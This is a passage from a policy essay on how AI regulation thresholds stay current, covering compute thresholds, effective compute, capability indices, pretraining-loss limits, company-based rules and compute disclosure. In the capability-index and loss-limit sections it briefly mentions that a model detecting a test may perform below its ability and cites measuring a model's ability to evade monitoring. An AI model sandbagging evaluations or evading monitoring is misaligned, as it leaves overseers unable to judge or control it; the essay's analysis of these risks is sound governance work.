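A filter can therefore be useful even if it is wrong about most of the models it covers. The calculation changes if coverage brings years of paperwork instead of one review, as critics of the EU's rules fear. If coverage cost $10 million per model, each extra catch would cost $140 million, and the chance of disaster would have to be above 14% to justify the expense.

The filter argument is much weaker for risky models that the threshold misses, because they never reach a second round of tests. Heim and Koessler think other laws partly deal with risky models that take little compute. This was reasonable in 2024, because such models were mostly specialised. It is harder to accept after DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's 2026 models, which were general-purpose and among the best available. The filter argument therefore supports a low threshold with light initial duties much more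 than a high threshold with heavy ones.

### Scheduled revision and expiry

The proposals for keeping a rule up to date differ in what they measure and in who has to act.

| Proposal | What the rule measures | How it stays current | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled revision | Training operations | An agency or legislature resets the number | Delay |
| Relative threshold | Operations compared with the largest run | Automatically | Strong models get cheaper as the threshold rises |
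| Efficiency adjustment | Operations multiplied by a factor for better methods | A regulator re-estimates the factor | Nobody knows the factor well |
| Capability index | Test scores | Testers add harder tests | Results come after training |
| Loss limit | Error in predicting text | Developers agree on each new limit | Ignores post-training |
| Company rule | Revenue or research spending | Legislators adjust for inflation | Misses small companies with strong models |
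| Compute disclosure | How a company divides its operations | Companies report regularly | Triggers nothing by itself |

Scheduled revision changes the least. The EU's Commission can already amend its threshold, California's technology department will recommend changes every year, and cryptographers give key lengths expiry dates. Revision deals with drift as long as the threshold starts low enough to last until the next change. If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of g each year, the threshold has to start at least

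g^(years between reviews + years before a change takes effect)

times below the compute that the capability needs now. For yearly reviews, this gives the following margins:

| Yearly saving (g) | Change takes effect after six months | Change takes effect after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 6 | 15 | 36 |
| 60 | 465 | 3,600 |

California's timetable roughly matches the last column. Cutting the delay from a year to six months improves accuracy more than settling most disputes over the starting threshold would.

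Expiry dates are harder to copy from cryptography. When a key length expires, users have to stop relying on it, which is the cautious outcome. If an AI threshold expired before the legislature agreed on a new one, developers might have no duties at all. A legislature could make the default cautious by writing into the law, for example, that the threshold falls by a factor of three every year unless the regulator sets another. Developers would then have a reason to take part in the review, because more of their models would come under the rules if the regulator didn't set a new threshold.

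Regulators also need evidence for choosing a new threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how governments could pause AI development, suggests using capability tests to recalibrate a compute threshold. Regulators could, for example, test many models for skill at cyberattacks, find the smallest training run that produced it, and set the threshold somewhat below that. The white paper opposes using the tests themselves to trigger a pause, because they can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. The recalibrated threshold would have the same limitation, since it would be based only on the dangers tested. In addition, a single small distilled model that passed the test could lower the threshold enough to cover a huge number of ordinary models.

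### Thresholds relative to the largest run

Kumar and Manning describe a threshold that moves with the largest training run. Every three months, a regulator would identify the largest existing model and cover any new model that used at least a tenth as much compute. Their median forecast is that this would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with 90% ranges that run from 6 to 35. By contrast, the median number of models above a fixed threshold of 10^25 grows by 32 in 2026 and by 48 in 2028. A relative threshold would therefore keep a regulator's workload fairly stable, though the actual number of models within a tenth of the largest in 2021 was 19, about twice what their method gives for that year.

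A threshold tied to the largest training run could be updated without a vote, but the regulator would need to know how much compute that run used. Companies rarely publish this, and Nesov's estimate for Claude Opus fell by three-quarters after a single disclosure. The regulator would have to collect the figures in confidence and then publish the threshold so that other developers could plan, which would reveal roughly how much compute the leading developer had used.

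One unusually large run could also exempt other companies' models. If the largest run took 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is a tenth of that, 5 × 10^25. If one company then trains a model with 10^28 operations, the threshold rises to 10^27, and all its rivals' next models may fall outside the rules even if they are more capable than the ones already covered.

The larger problem is that a relative threshold rises while the compute needed for a given capability falls. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in the largest training run, and the compute it needs then falls sixfold a year. The ratio between the threshold and the compute needed would change by a factor of 4 × 6 = 24 a year. If the threshold started at a tenth of that run's compute, the capability would fall below it in less than nine months,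 compared with 15 months for a fixed threshold.

Kumar and Manning say the choice of threshold depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier. A relative threshold therefore fits the EU's legal standard, but it works poorly if the concern is a particular dangerous ability.

### Thresholds adjusted for efficiency

Another approach is to count *effective compute*, the number of operations a developer would have needed with the methods of some earlier year:

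effective compute = C × g^t

A model's effective compute is C × g^t, where C is its actual training compute, g is the factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed each year, and t is the number of years since the reference date. DeepSeek's R1 took about 3.9 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. It came out 13 months after December 2023, the reference date used here. If g is 3, its effective compute was 3.9 × 10^24 × 3.3 = 1.3 × 10^25, so an adjusted threshold would have covered it.

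Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than plain compute, but much harder to measure. The difficulty is g. The table shows how many actual operations would reach 10^25 effective operations in December 2026:

| Yearly saving (g) | Three-year factor | Actual operations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6 | 216 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 60 | 216,000 | 4.6 × 10^19 |

The last figure is roughly the compute used for the experiments in the original transformer paper in 2017, so a law that used it would be absurd. Uncertainty about g has little effect on when to review a threshold but a large effect on an automatic adjustment, which multiplies by g every year.

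A regulator could ask each developer to measure the efficiency of its own methods instead of guessing one figure for the whole industry. If a published reference recipe reaches a certain loss with 10^22 operations and the developer's recipe reaches it with 2.5 × 10^21, the developer's methods are four times as efficient. A training run of 5 × 10^25 operations would then count as 2 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold.

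This would catch a developer with unusually good methods, but the test would have to use small models to be affordable. Gundlach and colleagues found that some improvements save much more compute at large scale, so tests on small models could understate the factor. A developer would also know which of its methods to leave out of the test, and the regulator would need access to the developer's most valuable secrets to check for omissions.

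Even an accurately adjusted threshold would cover a growing number of models as old capabilities became cheaper to develop. It should cover them if those capabilities are still dangerous, but a regulator would need far more staff.

### Capability indices

A rule could be based on what models can do instead of on compute. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* outlines the statistical method, which is common in educational testing. The method assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the two. Two models that were evaluated on different benchmarks can still be compared if other models were evaluated on both.

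A threshold on such an index handles both drift and substitution, because it applies whether an ability came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or another model's outputs. But it works only once a model is far enough along to test, so it suits decisions about release better than precautions during training.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the index to detect when AI has started to speed up AI research. The trigger is progress at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. The paper derives this from OpenAI's policy, which refers to a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the usual time, and Anthropic's, which refers to a doubled rate of progress. The two standards can be equivalent, because a year at double the earlier rate and three months at five times that rate each give 12 extra months of progress.

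The calculation for one company is

rate = (new score − old score) ÷ time between the two releases

Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, 134 days after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145, a rate of 43.6 points a year. Anthropic's scores had risen by 16.4 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so progress was 2.7 times as fast, well below the fivefold threshold. Mythos would have needed a score of about 175 to cross it.

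Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their trigger can only detect an acceleration that has already happened, because Mythos's score came from research done before Mythos existed. A company could also delay a release to lower its measured rate. The trigger responds only to a change of pace, so a company that kept improving at four times the old rate would never reach it, however capable its models became.

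Someone also has to update the index as models improve. Once leading models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, their scores no longer show which is more capable, and someone has to write a harder one. According to Anterola and colleagues, this was already happening by May 2026 to METR's "time horizon", which measures how long a task a model can complete, in hours of human work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, describes capabilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure. Using an index therefore means choosing new tests instead of revising a compute threshold. Anthropic and Epoch AI already use different sets of benchmarks, so their published scores are not directly comparable.

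Tests for particular dangers have further problems. Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm from cyberattacks as the number of attempts times the chance of success times the damage per success, and they can draw on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. They could not set a threshold for biological weapons, because tests of book knowledge are too easy for current models and there is no shared test of the whole process of making and using a weapon.

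A compute count avoids the problems that could make a biological threshold unreliable, as Anthropic's own trials show. Experts scored 1.82 times as well with help from Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as well with Opus 4.5, both below Anthropic's warning level of 2. Opus 4.6 was then slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small, so all three results might differ only by chance, and a model that detects a test may perform below its ability.

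### Limits on pretraining loss

Pachocki wants developers to use pretraining loss, also expressed as perplexity, to limit training as well as to compare models. In the proposal, as quoted by Davidmanheim, companies would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not train past a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for reading models' written reasoning. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

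Unlike a compute limit, a loss limit automatically accounts for better pretraining methods, because they lower the loss achieved with the same number of operations. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who prefers loss to compute for this reason. A developer can also watch the loss during a run and stop before it crosses the limit.

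But the proposal asks more of its measure than a filter does. A company that crosses a filter faces questions, while one that reaches a loss limit has to stop. Kaplan welcomed the idea but gave three drawbacks, which 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out:

1. *It misses reinforcement learning.* A limit of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.
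2. *Developers can game it.* They can change the training in ways that make the loss look worse without making the model weaker, which costs them almost nothing.
3. *It pushes companies toward reinforcement learning.* Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, show how easily a developer could game such a limit. A model that never writes the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it gives a probability of zero to something that does occur. A less obvious version would also work. If one token in a thousand contains a Z, and the developer trains the model to give each of these a probability of 10^−20, each adds about 46 to the total loss. This raises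 the average by 0.046, so a model with a loss of 0.69 would appear to have a loss of about 0.74. An auditor who read the training code would notice this trick, but the auditor and the company might disagree about whether a new tokenizer or training objective was also a trick.

Measurements can mislead even when nobody manipulates them. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate model. Suppose one model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and is always 99.9% confident, while another answers 80% correctly and is always 80% confident. The second model has the lower loss (0.50 against 0.69) and so looks better, even though it is less accurate, because its confidence matches its accuracy.

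Differences between tokenizers look easier to fix. If one company's model splits a passage into 200 tokens with an average loss of 0.9, and another's splits it into 300 with an average loss of 0.6, both have a total loss of 180 and predict the passage equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would give them the same score. Larsen and colleagues expect that an outside body could fairly easily prepare a shared set of texts for all companies.

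They are more concerned about research that continues under the limit. Companies would keep finding better methods without using them, and if the limit ended or one company broke it, progress could jump almost to where it would have been without it. Others could also steal the unused methods. They still support the proposal, preferably with limits on research into better pretraining, because even a temporary delay gives people time to prepare.

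Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures cover much of what loss leaves out, but two of them require the kind of tests that saturate or that a model may recognise. Lorica likewise treats the share of AI development done by AI, and progress in monitoring, as at least as important as the usual performance measures.

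### Rules for companies instead of models

Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan later proposed an alternative. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) argues that rules should apply to the largest AI developers, for example those that spend above a set amount on AI research each year, rather than to individual models.

Under this approach, a company remains covered even if it switches between pretraining, reinforcement learning and distillation to improve its models. The rules can also apply to models it never releases. Revenue and spending already appear in company accounts, and a threshold based on them would need revising much less often than one based on an operation count.

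A revenue test would cover a furniture chain with high sales but miss a new AI laboratory with none. If the chain spends $10 million a year on AI research and the laboratory spends $2 billion, a spending threshold between those amounts would exclude the chain and cover the laboratory. But a spending test would also give companies a reason to book research as product development, so a regulator would need accounting rules to distinguish the two.

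A company test does not always improve accuracy. The heavier duties in California's SB 53 apply only to companies that meet both the compute test and the revenue test, so the revenue test can only exclude companies. If the law had joined the two tests with "or", it would have covered every strong model Anthropic released in 2026, however many operations its training used. It would also have covered any company with enough revenue, such as a furniture chain, which is one reason to test research spending instead.

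A rule that covers companies above a spending threshold still fails when a small developer catches up. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the chips for a training run as large as R1's would cost less than $3 million, though salaries and experiments would cost much more. A spending threshold therefore goes out of date too, probably more slowly than a compute threshold. It also identifies only the company, so the regulator still has to decide which of that company's models to test. Compute is one of the few measures the regulator can use to decide this before the models exist.

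### Disclosure of how companies divide their compute

Governments could also require companies to report how they divide their compute among pretraining, reinforcement learning, experiments and serving customers. Outsiders currently know very little about this split. Kumar and Manning cite one estimate that training's share of AI compute will fall from about 40% in 2024 to 20% in 2028, and another that it will fall from 90% to 70%.

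Suppose a company uses 10^27 operations in each half of a year:

| Use | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 50% | 20% |
| Reinforcement learning | 10% | 40% |
| Research experiments | 20% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 20% | 20% |

Training takes 6 × 10^26 operations in each half, so the total does not show a large change in how the company improves its models. A regulator with the full table could see substitution as it happened and look for new risks from reinforcement learning. Disclosure would give officials better evidence for revising a threshold, though it would not replace one.

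The categories are hard to define. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to define them for a stricter policy, a limit on the compute that companies use to improve capabilities. They wanted a definition that reasonable experts would apply in the same way and that would still work if companies relabelled their activities. They prefer to exempt some safety work, so that companies can use the remaining compute for it, although counting everything a company does would be simplest. In doubtful cases they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress.

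To check the reports, an inspector would need access to the reporting company's own logs, because a cloud company's records do not show what the chips were doing. Companies would resist publishing the figures, since rivals could learn which methods were working, so a confidential report to the regulator is more realistic.

Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use very little compute as negligible. This is sensible for limiting how companies use their chips, but it leaves out some of the research that makes thresholds go out of date. Even a complete and honest report would not reveal the innovations that took the least compute in Barnett's study until a company used them in a large run.
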